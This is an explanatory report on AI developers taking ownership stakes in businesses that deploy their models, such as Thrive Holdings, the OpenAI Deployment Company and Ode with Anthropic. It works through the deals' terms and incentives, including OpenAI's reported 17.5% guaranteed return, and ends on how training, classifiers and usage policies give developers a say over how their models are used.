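# AI developers taking ownership stakes in the businesses that deploy their models

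## What it means for an AI developer to own a business that uses its models

An AI developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI, trains AI models and supplies them to others. Developers have mostly sold access to their models and left customers, or the consulting firms those customers hire, to fit the models into the daily work of a bank or a clinic. But Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026) reports that AI companies are now taking on work that once belonged to consultancies, betting that helping customers use AI will matter as much as building it.

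Some developers also own all or part of businesses that use their models. A stake is a share in the ownership of a company, and it brings a claim on the profits and sometimes votes. Since 2025 OpenAI has taken a stake in a company that buys accounting and IT firms, and has set up a business that it controls to build AI systems inside other companies. Anthropic has founded a services company with three financial firms. xAI has bought the social network X.

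A developer can get its model into use without owning the businesses that deploy it. Anthropic reaches very large companies through independent firms such as Accenture, Deloitte and PwC, and plans to keep doing so. Ownership must therefore add something that a sales contract does not. What it adds depends on where the owned business sits in the supply chain and what rights come with the stake.

### From the model to the patient

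Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman* (2026) gives the example of a network of physician practices whose clinicians lose hours each day to notes, medical coding and prior authorizations. A prior authorization is an insurer's advance agreement to pay for a treatment. Suppose the network wants Claude, Anthropic's model, to draft requests for these authorizations, including one for a patient with back pain who needs a scan.

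Anthropic trains Claude on computing power rented largely from Amazon and Google. The practices can buy access to Claude directly from Anthropic or through a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing over the internet and offers models from several developers alongside its own. The cloud provider keeps a fee on the sales it handles. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, reports that Anthropic earned about 44% of its revenue through cloud marketplaces between January and September 2026, up from 11% in 2023.

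To get the scan approved, the network of practices needs access to the model, and somebody has to connect it to the patient records, write its instructions, decide which drafts a clinician must read before they go out, and fix the system when an insurer changes its forms. A firm that does this work is an integrator. Its engineers often work inside the customer's business for months, and the industry calls them forward deployed engineers. The network of practices is the deployer because it uses the model in its own work.

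The patient at the end of the chain chose the doctor but none of these companies. If the draft leaves out the six weeks of physiotherapy that the patient has already tried, the insurer may refuse the scan. The fault could lie with the model, the integrator's link to the records, or a clinician who signed the draft without reading it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) attributes the difficulty to how knowledge is spread along such a chain. Users know best what they want the system to do, and therefore the consequences of a failure. But they may not know about limitations that people earlier in the chain have already found, so nobody has all the information.

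AI supply chains branch and loop back on themselves. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to identify ties between organisations involved in AI. After filtering, its dataset contains 4,520 organisations and more than 37,000 links. The paper distinguishes several kinds of tie, including provision, in which one organisation supplies another with goods, services or access; investment, which is a flow of capital; and ownership, which covers acquisitions and subsidiaries. Anthropic's supply of Claude to an integrator is provision. When Anthropic also owns part of that integrator, the two companies have a second tie, which can change how they behave as supplier and customer.

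### What an owner gets

The simplest effect of ownership is that the developer gets a claim on the business's profit as well as payment for the model. Suppose the physician network from the earlier example pays the integrator $1,000,000 a year. The integrator spends $500,000 on engineers and $300,000 on the model, which leaves a profit of $200,000. The developer receives the $300,000 whether or not it has a stake, but if it owns 60% of the integrator, it also has a claim on $120,000 of the profit.

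If the developer raises the price of the model by $100,000 and nothing else changes, the integrator's profit falls to $100,000.

| Developer's stake in the integrator | Developer's income, model at $300,000 | Developer's income, model at $400,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $300,000 | $400,000 |
| 10% | $320,000 | $410,000 |
| 60% | $420,000 | $460,000 |
| 100% | $500,000 | $500,000 |

If a developer owns a share *s* of an integrator, each extra dollar it charges the integrator for its model is worth 1 − *s* dollars to the developer, because it bears *s* dollars of the cost as an owner. A sole owner therefore gains nothing by raising the price, while a part owner gains at the other owners' expense. The developer's incentive to charge more thus depends on the size of its stake. This calculation ignores what the developer spends on running the model and assumes that the integrator cannot switch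 to a cheaper one.

Contracts can also divide profits differently from share ownership. For example, outside investors in OpenAI's deployment business get a guaranteed minimum return of 17.5% and a cap on their profits, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026).

A shareholder can have a claim on a company's profits without any vote on its decisions. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, all of it in non-voting stock. Anthropic's seven co-founders kept control through a single share of a special class, as Lichtenberg reports. The size of a stake is therefore a poor guide to corporate control, meaning the power to decide what a company does.

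That power can also come from seats on the board of directors, which sets strategy, approves budgets and oversees legal compliance, or from a contract. The fullest public account of what such deals contain is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), for which staff of the US Federal Trade Commission read internal documents from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. In at least one partnership, the investor's executives could consult with or advise the developer, and in at least one, the investor got advance notice of important decisions. Until 2024, Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board who could attend meetings but not vote. It continued to receive information after giving up the seat.

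Access to information may matter as much as voting rights. The investors in the FTC's study could see technical details of the models, customer usage and revenue figures, and some of the agreements let the partners place engineers in each other's companies. These investors were cloud companies that had invested in AI developers, so the study isn't direct evidence about developers that invest in their customers, but a developer could ask an integrator for any of the same rights. The FTC's staff also caution that the rights, and how much the companies used them, varied from deal to deal, and this caution applies to both kinds of investment.

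Ownership takes several forms, which differ mainly in who can overrule whom.

A developer that owns all of a business has all the votes, picks the directors, keeps all the profit and can merge the business into its own. Tomoro, a consulting and engineering firm with about 150 deployment staff, is an indirect example. OpenAI agreed to acquire it as part of the new OpenAI Deployment Company, which OpenAI only partly owns (OpenAI, 2026).

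A majority owner holds more than half of the votes and can normally choose the directors, but its partners also have money at risk and may have negotiated a veto over particular decisions. OpenAI is in this position at the Deployment Company. A minority owner has too few votes to decide a vote alone. It may be a passive investor, or it may have a board seat and a contract that make it one of the strongest influences on the business.

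In a joint venture, two or more companies found and own a business for a shared purpose. One example is the services company Anthropic founded with the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman and the bank Goldman Sachs. GIC (2026), a Singaporean investor that also funded it, describes it as a standalone entity with Anthropic's engineers embedded in its team. The company is legally separate from Anthropic but works closely with it every day, which makes it harder to say whose company it is. A joint venture may also have a majority owner.

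A venture-fund investment usually gives a developer the least control. A venture fund buys small stakes in many young companies, expects many of them to fail, and hopes the gains from a few will cover the losses on the rest. A developer that runs or invests in such a fund may own small parts of dozens of businesses that use its model without directing any of them, though it may still learn a lot about what they are building.

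A developer can also acquire a stake without paying cash. Lamba and Hu (2025) report in *OpenAI takes stake in Thrive Holdings in latest enterprise AI push* that OpenAI got its stake in Thrive Holdings, which buys accounting and IT firms, in return for a dedicated research team and other resources. For a developer whose scarcest asset is people who understand its models, this is a cheap way to buy a stake. It also puts the developer's staff inside the business from the start.

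### Why private equity firms are in these deals

Many of the co-owners are private equity firms, which buy companies with their clients' money, change how those companies are run, and later try to sell them at a profit. The companies a firm currently owns are called its portfolio companies.

Buyers often price a company as a multiple of its yearly earnings, so these firms have a strong interest in anything that cuts costs. Suppose a firm pays $100 million for a group of physician practices that earns $10 million a year, or ten times its earnings. Software then cuts paperwork costs by $2 million a year, raising earnings to $12 million. If the next buyer believes the saving will last and pays the same multiple, the group sells for $120 million, $20 million more than the firm paid.

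Private equity firms can give AI developers a faster way to reach mid-sized companies. These companies, the usual targets of private equity, tend to lack engineers who can install a frontier model, and approaching them one at a time is slow. A private equity firm can introduce a developer to all the companies it owns. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic partner with private equity* calls these portfolios a built-in distribution channel, and adds that Anthropic hopes to develop deployment "templates" that it can copy from one company to the next. OpenAI says its investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses. Private equity firms also generally have more practice than engineers in making reluctant organisations change how they work.

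Quartz (2026) reports that the first customers of Anthropic's venture will include both independent businesses and portfolio companies of the venture's investors. According to TechInformed, Bain, a consultancy that has invested in the Deployment Company, has promised its private equity clients and their portfolio companies priority access to the two firms' joint work. When a portfolio company buys from an integrator that its owner partly owns, its decision is weaker evidence that the service is worth the price than the same decision by a company with no such tie.

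The developer, though, does not own these portfolio companies. If Blackstone owned the physician network, Anthropic would have a stake in the integrator but not in the practices, so the practices would remain its arm's-length customers. By contrast, OpenAI has a stake in Thrive Holdings, which owns the accounting and IT firms that use the models. This gives OpenAI an indirect stake in those firms and a claim on what they earn from their clients.

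### Upstream and downstream

Cen and colleagues call an organisation upstream of another if it provides inputs that the other needs for its work on AI, and they call the recipient downstream. The cloud provider is upstream of the developer, and the integrator and the practices are downstream. An organisation can own a stake in another that is upstream or downstream of it.

The largest and most familiar stakes are upstream ones, in which a cloud or chip company owns part of a developer. Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI in October 2025, and Amazon and Google hold the shares in Anthropic described above. These owners are usually also suppliers to the developer, and that trade can matter as much as the investment. OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter ending September 30, 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026).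 Anthropic writes in its share prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are at once its investors, customers, distributors and competitors, and that the resulting conflicts are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate."

This section covers downstream stakes, in which a developer owns part of a business that uses its model or installs it for others. A supplier's stake in a developer can also create conflicts, but in a downstream stake the developer is the owner. Amazon, which owns part of Anthropic, can press it over the price and supply of computing power, and learns about Anthropic's business in the process. A developer that owns an integrator may be able to influence which model a clinic gets and what the model may do there, and it may learn about the clinic. Unlike Amazon's stake in Anthropic, owning an integrator also brings the developer closer to the patient.

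The distinction between upstream and downstream is harder to apply when ownership runs in a loop, as it sometimes does. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Takes Stake in Thrive Holdings, Adding to Circular Deals* (2025) reports that Thrive Capital, one of OpenAI's top investors, set up Thrive Holdings, in which OpenAI then took a stake. Cen and colleagues point out that a closed loop has no clear upstream or downstream. Some loops are signs of an industry that can sustain itself, while others, in which companies invest in each other in a circle, may inflate the apparent value of every company involved. The distinction still applies to a single link in the loop. The accounting firms use OpenAI's models and OpenAI does not depend on theirs, so that stake is downstream regardless of the other ownership ties.

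### What changes when one owner holds several links

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which hospitals use two models. One turns doctors' dictation into text for the patient record, and the other uses the record to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. An update improves the dictation model overall but makes it worse at transcribing a few medical terms spoken by doctors with certain accents. The resulting small errors in the records cause the sepsis model to miss high-risk patients, and hospitals stop using it. If separate firms supply the two models, the sepsis firm may never learn the cause, or even that the dictation firm exists.

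If one firm owns the whole chain behind a hospital's AI system, repairs may become more manageable, because the firm knows every product in the chain and can test an update before the hospital uses it. Finding the exact error may get harder because the systems are so tightly connected, and the firm may rely on large-scale testing instead. The hospital can no longer replace the faulty part and keep the rest. The firm has little reason to admit fault, it can blame the way the hospital installed the system, and without regulation outsiders can't see what happens inside it. This is a thought experiment without data, and it assumes full integration and a bundle that the hospital must accept whole. A developer with a tenth of an integrator's shares might have neither the same knowledge of the products nor the same control over the hospital. Still, common ownership could make a system both easier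 to repair and harder to challenge, so such deals have to be judged case by case.

For the physician network, those particulars begin with who decides how the model is used. The practices, the integrator and Anthropic may disagree about whether a clinician has to read every request before it goes to the insurer, and a stake may or may not give Anthropic the final say. It is also not obvious who can credibly check the system's performance when the company that trained the model shares in the profits of the firm that installed it. Another question is whether the arrangement shuts out other businesses, such as a rival developer that wants to sell to the same practices or an independent integrator that needs Claude to serve its own clients, or merely gives them a stronger competitor. One network of clinics matters little to anyone but its patients, but the investors in these ventures have thousands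 of businesses to offer. If most of those businesses agreed to similar arrangements, how much of the economy would end up under a few decision-makers?

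## The main deals since 2025 and their terms

The companies in these deals have announced their partners and, in some cases, how much they raised. They have disclosed little about the size of each stake and almost nothing about voting rights, board seats or customer data. Many of the figures therefore come from press reports that cite anonymous sources. In the table, "reported" marks terms based on press reports.

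| Business | Developer's share | What the developer put in |
|---|---|---|
| X (March 2025) | xAI, all of it | New xAI shares |
| Thrive Holdings (December 2025) | OpenAI, size undisclosed | A research team and other resources (reported) |
| OpenAI Deployment Company (May 2026) | OpenAI, a majority | About $500 million (reported) |
| Ode with Anthropic (announced May 2026) | Anthropic, a minority (reported) | About $300 million (reported) |
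| European consultancy with Hg (planned) | Anthropic, size undisclosed (reported) | Cash from its own funds (reported) |

Before 2025, developers helped launch smaller funds that invested in startups. OpenAI announced a $100 million Startup Fund in 2021, with money from Microsoft and other partners but none of its own. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, legally owned the fund until 2024. That year, the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures launched the $100 million Anthology Fund with Anthropic. Menlo supplied the cash, and Anthropic gave the startups credits to spend on Claude. Both funds steered startups towards a developer's models without the developer paying for the shares. The later deals are larger, and the developer itself owns a stake in each.

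### xAI, X and SpaceX

On March 28, 2025, Elon Musk announced that xAI had acquired the social network X in exchange for xAI shares. He valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion ($45 billion less $12 billion of debt). At those values, X's shareholders received about 29% of the combined company, and xAI's earlier shareholders kept the rest. Musk controlled both companies, and no outside buyer tested either valuation. A higher value for X would have shifted part of the combined company from xAI's investors to X's.

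Musk said the deal would combine the data, models, computing power, distribution and staff of xAI and X. xAI was already training on posts from X and offering its chatbot, Grok, to X's users. Once it owned X, it no longer needed another company's agreement to do either.

SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, then announced in February 2026 that it had acquired xAI, again for shares. According to press reports, the deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, which would give xAI's shareholders a fifth of the combined company. SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026 (Parekh, 2026), so public investors in SpaceX now also own part of xAI's social network and of the model that answers questions on it.

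### OpenAI and Thrive Holdings

OpenAI announced its stake in Thrive Holdings on December 1, 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). It promised to embed research, product and engineering teams in the companies Thrive Holdings owns, starting with accounting and IT services, where staff do large volumes of rule-based work. It did not disclose the size of the stake or any voting rights.

According to the Reuters report by Lamba and Hu, OpenAI paid for its stake with staff time and other resources. An outsider can't tell which side got the better deal without knowing what those resources cost and what the stake is worth. As an invented example, suppose OpenAI sends 30 people who each cost it $1 million a year, and receives 5% of a business worth $1 billion. That $50 million stake would cost OpenAI $30 million if the team stays one year and $90 million if it stays three.

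The data may be worth more to OpenAI than the shares. Joshua Kushner, who runs both Thrive Holdings and the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, said in the announcement that the acquired businesses combine knowledge of their industries with data from real work, and that this can make models better at particular tasks. An accounting firm, for example, has thousands of finished tax returns and its accountants' corrections to the drafts, and a developer can use those corrections to train a model. Kushner did not say whether the improved models would be custom ones that only Thrive's firms use or the ones OpenAI sells to everyone, in which case rivals of the firms that supplied the data would benefit too.

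OpenAI announced no terms on who owns the software its engineers build with Thrive's accountants. Either company might own it, or both might. Thrive could keep the tools from its competitors if it had exclusive rights, but OpenAI could sell them to those competitors if it had rights of its own. OpenAI described the work as a repeatable model for other industries, so it evidently expects to use at least the methods elsewhere.

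### The OpenAI Deployment Company

In May 2026, OpenAI announced its next venture, the OpenAI Deployment Company, in which it holds a controlling majority stake. The company's 19 partners are investment firms, consultancies and integrators. The private equity firm TPG leads the group, with Advent, Bain Capital and Brookfield as co-leads. The company started with more than $4 billion to fund its growth and acquisitions.

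Reported valuations indicate roughly how the partners divided the ownership. Axios puts the company's value at $10 billion before the new investment and $14 billion after it. If the whole $4 billion came from outside investors, they hold about 29% of the company and OpenAI holds up to 71%. Axios' *Why private equity is making deals with the AI giants* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, adds that OpenAI is investing about $500 million. If that sum is part of the $4 billion, the outside investors hold 25%.

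OpenAI also has an option to invest a further $1 billion and holds super-voting shares, which carry more votes than ordinary ones, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company, a $10bn enterprise AI bet* (2026). With about 70% of the shares, OpenAI would win most votes anyway, but the extra votes could let it keep control if it later sold enough of its stake to own less than half.

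The purchase of Tomoro brought the company about 150 people and work for clients such as Tesco and Virgin Atlantic. The purchase of Northslope in July 2026, on undisclosed terms, raised the number of embedded engineers to several hundred, Axios reports. OpenAI is also temporarily lending the company some of its own engineers, according to *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*, 赵's Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report. After both purchases, the company was still choosing its first customers and planned to favour businesses with long ties to OpenAI.

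In its announcement, OpenAI calls the company both a standalone business unit and an extension of OpenAI, so a customer might reasonably ask which firm it is dealing with. OpenAI expects both firms to learn from each engagement, work out which solutions apply widely and take those lessons to other organisations. A bank's competitors could therefore benefit from what the engineers learned at the bank, even if nobody outside saw its records. OpenAI announced no rule on whether it may train models on customers' data.

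Vinn and Hu reported for Reuters in March 2026 that, according to a person familiar with the plans, the company would charge for installing systems, take a share of the revenue from products it develops, and co-own new products. They were also the first to describe the deal's most unusual term, a guaranteed return for the investors.

### What a 17.5% guarantee would cost

Vinn and Hu reported that OpenAI was offering private equity firms preferred shares with a guaranteed minimum return of 17.5%. Preferred shareholders get paid before ordinary shareholders. In May, Axios reported that the investors can leave after five years with a 17.5% gain guaranteed by OpenAI, and that any earnings above that are capped. The Next Web describes the 17.5% as an annual return. OpenAI's announcement mentions neither the guarantee nor the cap.

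On $4 billion, 17.5% is $700 million. If the investors receive that sum every year and then get their $4 billion back, they collect $7.5 billion in total. If instead nobody pays them until they leave, and each year's return is added to the amount on which the next is calculated, the sum owed is

$4 billion × 1.175⁵ ≈ $9.0 billion.

It passes $4.7 billion after one year, $5.5 billion after two, $6.5 billion after three and $7.6 billion after four.

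| Meaning of "17.5%" | Paid during the five years | Due at the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single gain over the whole period | Nothing | $4.7 billion | $4.7 billion |
| A yearly return, paid out | $3.5 billion | $4.0 billion | $7.5 billion |
| A yearly return, compounded | Nothing | $9.0 billion | $9.0 billion |

The 17.5% return is more likely annual than a single gain over the five years. Axios' wording fits either reading, but a single gain would amount to only about 3.3% a year, and Vinn and Hu's sources called the return significantly higher than preferred shares typically offer. It is unclear from the reports whether the return compounds.

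The compounded sum also depends on when the investors pay. OpenAI announced that the company would launch with more than $4 billion, but The Next Web reported that the investors would contribute roughly that amount over five years. If they paid $800 million at the start of each year, the sum would be about $6.7 billion, because the later instalments would have less time to grow. If OpenAI's own $500 million is part of the $4 billion, the guarantee covers only $3.5 billion, and the largest figure falls from $9.0 billion to $7.8 billion.

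OpenAI may not have to pay these sums in full, because a guarantor pays only the difference between the promised amount and the value of the investors' shares. Suppose the promised amount compounds to $9.0 billion, outside investors hold 4/14 of the company, and OpenAI holds the rest.

| Value of the company after five years | Investors' shares | OpenAI's top-up | OpenAI's shares minus the top-up |
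|---|---|---|---|
| $7 billion | $2.0 billion | $7.0 billion | −$2.0 billion |
| $14 billion | $4.0 billion | $5.0 billion | $5.0 billion |
| $21 billion | $6.0 billion | $3.0 billion | $12.0 billion |
| $31.4 billion | $9.0 billion | Nothing | $22.4 billion |

The guarantee will cost OpenAI money unless the company more than doubles in value, from $14 billion to about $31 billion. Below that level, OpenAI bears the whole of any loss. The company's value differs by $7 billion between the first two rows, and OpenAI's position differs by the same amount, although OpenAI owns only about 71% of the shares. Above the cap on investors' profits, wherever it is set, OpenAI would keep nearly all of any further gain. The cap would therefore reduce the investors' share if the venture succeeded spectacularly, whereas The Next Web argues that they would take more than usual.

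A company that owns 71% of a business gains 29 cents from every extra dollar it charges that business, which gives it a reason to overcharge. If OpenAI has to make up whatever the investors lose, it will eventually have to pay those 29 cents back. It then has almost as little reason to overcharge the Deployment Company as a sole owner would. However, the higher price would bring in revenue now, while the repayment would not be due for five years. A company preparing to sell shares to the public might well prefer the early revenue.

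Because of the promise, OpenAI needs the Deployment Company to grow by about 17.5% a year until 2031. This gives OpenAI an incentive to build systems that customers keep paying for, but also to sign up customers quickly.

om.co's *More Magic Math from OpenAI?* (2026) argues that no healthy business would need to offer such a guarantee and that OpenAI did so because it needed cash. Anthropic's deal had no such guarantee, according to Vinn and Hu's sources, and still attracted large investors, which gives the criticism some support. But Anthropic raised much less and took a stake no larger than those of its main partners. OpenAI's investors accepted a limit on their profits and left control with OpenAI, and they may have received the guarantee in return.

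The guaranteed minimum return also makes the $10 billion valuation less informative, because investors who have one have much less reason to argue about the price than buyers of ordinary shares, who lose money if it was too high. The Next Web expects accountants and securities regulators to ask whether the guarantee is a form of debt. If OpenAI goes public in 2027, as Parekh expects, its prospectus may give the first official account of the terms.

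### Ode with Anthropic

Anthropic, Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs announced their services company on May 4, 2026, and it launched in July under the name Ode with Anthropic. According to Axios' unnamed sources, Anthropic is a minority shareholder on a par with Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman. The sources put both the initial funding and the company's value at $1.5 billion.

Just before the announcement, Stocktwits' *IPO-Bound Anthropic Is Reportedly Teaming Up With Blackstone, Goldman Sachs*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Anthropic, Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman would each invest about $300 million and Goldman Sachs about $150 million. If ownership is proportional to investment, the first three each own 20%, Goldman Sachs owns 10%, and investors such as Apollo, General Atlantic and GIC own the remaining 30%. Anthropic would then need other investors'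 support to win a vote, and the financial firms could outvote it if they agreed. But the partners have not published the voting rules, and a contract could give Anthropic a veto that a 20% stake alone would not.

Ode's engineers come mainly from Fractional AI, an existing firm that the venture acquired in May. Hellman & Friedman (2026) describes Ode as built on that firm. Fractional AI's founders, Chris Taylor and Eddie Siegel, became Ode's chief executive and chief technology officer, and its staff work alongside engineers from Anthropic. In August Ode bought a second consultancy, Casper Studios, for an undisclosed price (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic's Ode buys the consultancy Casper Studios*). *Anthropic-Affiliated AI Services Company Ode Acquires Casper Studios* (Millward, 2026) attributes the purchase to Casper's skill in connecting Claude to the systems that a customer's staff already use.

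Ode's founders call their approach "Claude-first", meaning that they use Anthropic's models where they can and rivals' models where they can't (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm*). A customer could therefore get another developer's model for a task that Claude does badly, but the people choosing the model work for a company that Anthropic partly owns.

The best information on what customers get comes from Le Fil IA's *Ode, la société d'Anthropic soutenue par des fonds de capital-investissement* (2026), a French news item written by AI agents. It reports that Ode works with several dozen companies. Most pay a fixed fee, and fewer than a tenth pay bonuses tied to results. Most also own the software Ode builds and may resell it without paying royalties. Ode charged one customer, LogicGate, which sells software for managing risk and legal compliance,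 a few million dollars to build an AI agent that cuts the time to set up a new client from 120 days to 90 or fewer. LogicGate owns the agent outright and is selling it to other companies.

If that account is right, Ode's customers have a stronger claim to their software than the Deployment Company's customers would have under the plan to co-own new products. But Ode's customers would still depend on Anthropic if their software needs Claude to run. Owning the software also doesn't settle what Anthropic may learn from the data that passes through it, and the partners' announcements include no terms on this.

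### The planned consultancy with Hg

The Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Anthropic is planning a similar company in Europe with Hg, a private equity firm based in London (relayed in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic and Hg reportedly plan AI consultancy for European firms*). Both companies declined to comment to the newspaper.

The sources describe an independent company with offices in London and Berlin that would open by the end of 2026. It would place engineers and consultants mainly in companies that sell software to other businesses, and also work with businesses that Hg owns. Anthropic would pay for its share from its own balance sheet, and Hg through the funds it manages. Hg already has about 150 AI specialists who help its portfolio companies, and one source expected the new firm to work alongside them. The total investment, each side's share, the voting rights and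 the treatment of data are unknown.

### The case for the deals

Both developers argue that many businesses lack the staff to deploy a frontier model. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) names community banks, mid-sized manufacturers and regional health systems as organisations that could benefit from AI but can't build and run the systems themselves. In the partners' joint release (Anthropic, 2026), Blackstone's president, Jon Gray, calls the shortage of firms skilled at installing AI one of the most significant bottlenecks to its adoption.

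One published example supports the argument. The Spanish bank BBVA had spent months building a tool to analyse credit risk when an OpenAI engineer proposed a new design, in which some AI agents check the output of others. The tool's accuracy rose from below 60% to 80%, according to the Chinese summary of the Wall Street Journal report. However, BBVA is a founding partner of the Deployment Company, so it has an interest in the company's success, and there is no comparison with what an independent integrator would have achieved.

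A shortage of engineers is a good reason to start a services firm, but it doesn't explain why a developer should own one. The purchases also haven't done much about the shortage so far, because when Ode buys Casper Studios or the Deployment Company buys Northslope, the same engineers get a new employer. The ventures add to the supply only if they hire and train people who would otherwise do other work. Ode is recruiting, but it wants experienced engineers, whom other companies want too.

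The developers' better argument is that their models change quickly. According to the joint release, Claude's abilities shift monthly or even weekly, and engineers who work closely with Anthropic's researchers can design systems that improve with each new model. OpenAI makes the same argument for the Deployment Company, whose engineers are to build for what OpenAI's models will soon be able to do. An independent integrator usually learns of a new model when everyone else does. But a developer could brief independent firms under a confidentiality agreement, so the argument supports close cooperation more than ownership.

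Money was probably a stronger motive. Vinn and Hu's sources said that joint ventures could absorb the high initial cost of sending engineers to customers, which would ease the pressure on both developers before they sold shares to the public. This works better for Anthropic than for OpenAI because, under ordinary accounting rules, a company that controls another includes the other's costs in its own accounts, whereas a minority shareholder generally records only its share of the profit or loss. Matt Kropp of Boston Consulting Group told the same reporters that the developers were racing to lock in business customers, who find it much harder to switch once a customised model is part of their systems.

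Axios describes the deals as both offensive and defensive for the private equity firms. The ventures might grow into AI-based versions of the consultancy McKinsey and earn huge returns, and in the meantime the firms get expertise they know they lack. Patrick Healy, chief executive of Hellman & Friedman, called the near-term value to his firm's portfolio companies "substantial".

At least two private equity firms declined to join either venture, Vinn and Hu report. One was Thoma Bravo, among the largest buyers of software companies. Its managing partner doubted the ventures' long-term profits, and many of its portfolio companies were already using AI. Some investors pointed out that a large private equity firm can deal directly with OpenAI and Anthropic without investing. They thought the deals partly reflected pressure on such firms to show their own clients that they have a plan for AI.

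Fortune (2026) argues that Anthropic's venture undercuts traditional consultants because it combines installing the model with owning it. Yet Bain & Company, Capgemini and McKinsey all invested in OpenAI's equivalent venture. Axios offers a generous explanation, that the firms will understand OpenAI's plans better and can pass that knowledge on to clients, and a cynical one, that OpenAI has persuaded them to help pay for their own replacement.

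Investors in either venture reportedly may not invest in the other. Goldman Sachs is the exception, and Axios suggests that both developers wanted the bank's help to go public. Goldman later led Anthropic's listing.

### Whether the deals are circular

Bloomberg Law counted the Thrive stake among the AI industry's "circular deals". In the simplest kind, a supplier invests in a customer, which spends the money on the supplier's product. Suppose a developer invests $300 million in an integrator, which spends $200 million of it on the developer's model for trial projects that nobody pays for. The developer reports $200 million of revenue, but that money came from its own investment. If outside customers then pay the integrator $500 million for finished systems, there is real demand behind the revenue. The test is therefore how much money comes from people with no stake in the deal.

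OpenAI can't easily inflate its revenue in this way through the Deployment Company. Because OpenAI controls the company, accounting rules require it to combine their accounts and cancel out sales between them, so only payments from outsiders count. Anthropic, as a minority owner, could normally report Claude sales to Ode as revenue. But Ode's customers pay it fees, and Anthropic's reported $300 million is tiny compared with the tens of billions of dollars that the largest AI developers now take in each year.

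Some of those fees come from companies that the investors own, so a private equity firm could indirectly raise the value of its shares in the venture by making its portfolio companies buy services they don't need. The firm would usually lose money by doing this. Suppose it owns 5% of the venture and orders a portfolio company to spend $1 million a year on a system that saves nothing. If buyers value the portfolio company at ten times its earnings, its value falls by $10 million. Even if they valued the venture at 20 times its revenue, the firm's share of the resulting $20 million gain would be only $1 million. The trade makes sense for the firm only when someone else bears the loss, for example when it holds its stake in the venture and the portfolio company through funds with different clients.

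Thrive Holdings is a harder case, because its loop with Thrive Capital and OpenAI consists of ownership and services instead of cash. Good news about AI in the accounting firms raises the value of Thrive Holdings and may also raise that of OpenAI, which gives Kushner's investors two reasons to present the results favourably. But the accounting and IT firms earn their fees from ordinary businesses outside the loop. If AI lets the firms do the same work with less labour, the saving will show up in the profits they earn from those customers.

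A financing loop can also concentrate risk without inflating anything. PitchBook (2026) notes that if Amazon or Google retreated, Anthropic would lose revenue and investment at the same time. The service ventures have the same weakness on a smaller scale. A private equity firm that lost confidence in the Deployment Company could refuse it more funding and, in the same week, send its portfolio companies to another integrator.

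## When a stake gives the developer a say over how a model is used

Control over deployment is the power to decide which tasks a model gets, what permissions it has, what human checks apply, and when to switch it off. A developer can have this power without corporate control, or the reverse. For example, a developer may be able to stop a customer's work in an afternoon without owning any shares in that customer. Holding every vote at an integrator, however, doesn't give a developer the right to run the integrator's customers.

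The deployer starts with most of the power over how a model is used. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) leave users of its AI agents, which carry out tasks on a person's behalf, to decide "what access, authority, and instructions you give them", and make those users responsible for overseeing the agents. A developer can gain some of this power through model training, contracts, embedded engineers, or ownership.

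Some of these routes let the developer order others to act, for example by requiring a clinician to read every draft. Others only let it withhold something of its own, usually the model. Either power is of little use if the developer can't see what is going wrong.

### Training and default behaviour

A developer starts to influence how its model is used before it has any customers, by training the model to decline some requests and treat others with care. It can also add classifiers, which are programs that scan requests and answers for forbidden material. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, these safeguards may block an answer even when the customer has broken no rule. Customers with certain high-risk uses, such as in cybersecurity or the life sciences, can apply for adjusted safeguards.

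Through training, a developer can influence how a model behaves for every customer without needing anyone downstream to cooperate. But training works only in general terms. Anthropic could train Claude to point out when a doctor's notes are ambiguous, and an integrator could then instruct the model to return only a billing code. Training also can't determine whether a person reads the answer, or whether the clinic should have used a model for the job.

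How much the developer sees depends on where the model runs. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified work at the US defence department. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the models run only in the cloud, behind classifiers that OpenAI operates and updates. OpenAI expects this to let it check for itself that the department isn't using the models for mass domestic surveillance, among other things. It declined to put models on devices in the field. OpenAI has this control without owning a stake in the department.

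Classifiers are better at finding forbidden uses than at finding bad work, because a request for help with a weapon looks suspicious wherever it comes from, while a bill with the wrong code looks like a correct one.

### Contracts and usage policies

A usage policy is a set of rules that a developer attaches to its contracts. Anthropic's applies to businesses that buy Claude directly, businesses that get it through a cloud provider, and people who use products built on it. It therefore covers even companies that have never dealt with Anthropic.

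Some of the rules ban a use outright, and others require human checks. For decisions with serious consequences for an individual, Anthropic requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" the model's recommendation, with the authority to change it, and requires the customer to tell the individual that AI was involved. If a doctor orders a scan for a patient with back pain, for example, an insurer may let Claude approve the request without human review where the law permits, but a qualified person must review a refusal. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) are broader and vaguer. They bar "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review", and the sensitive areas include medicine and insurance.

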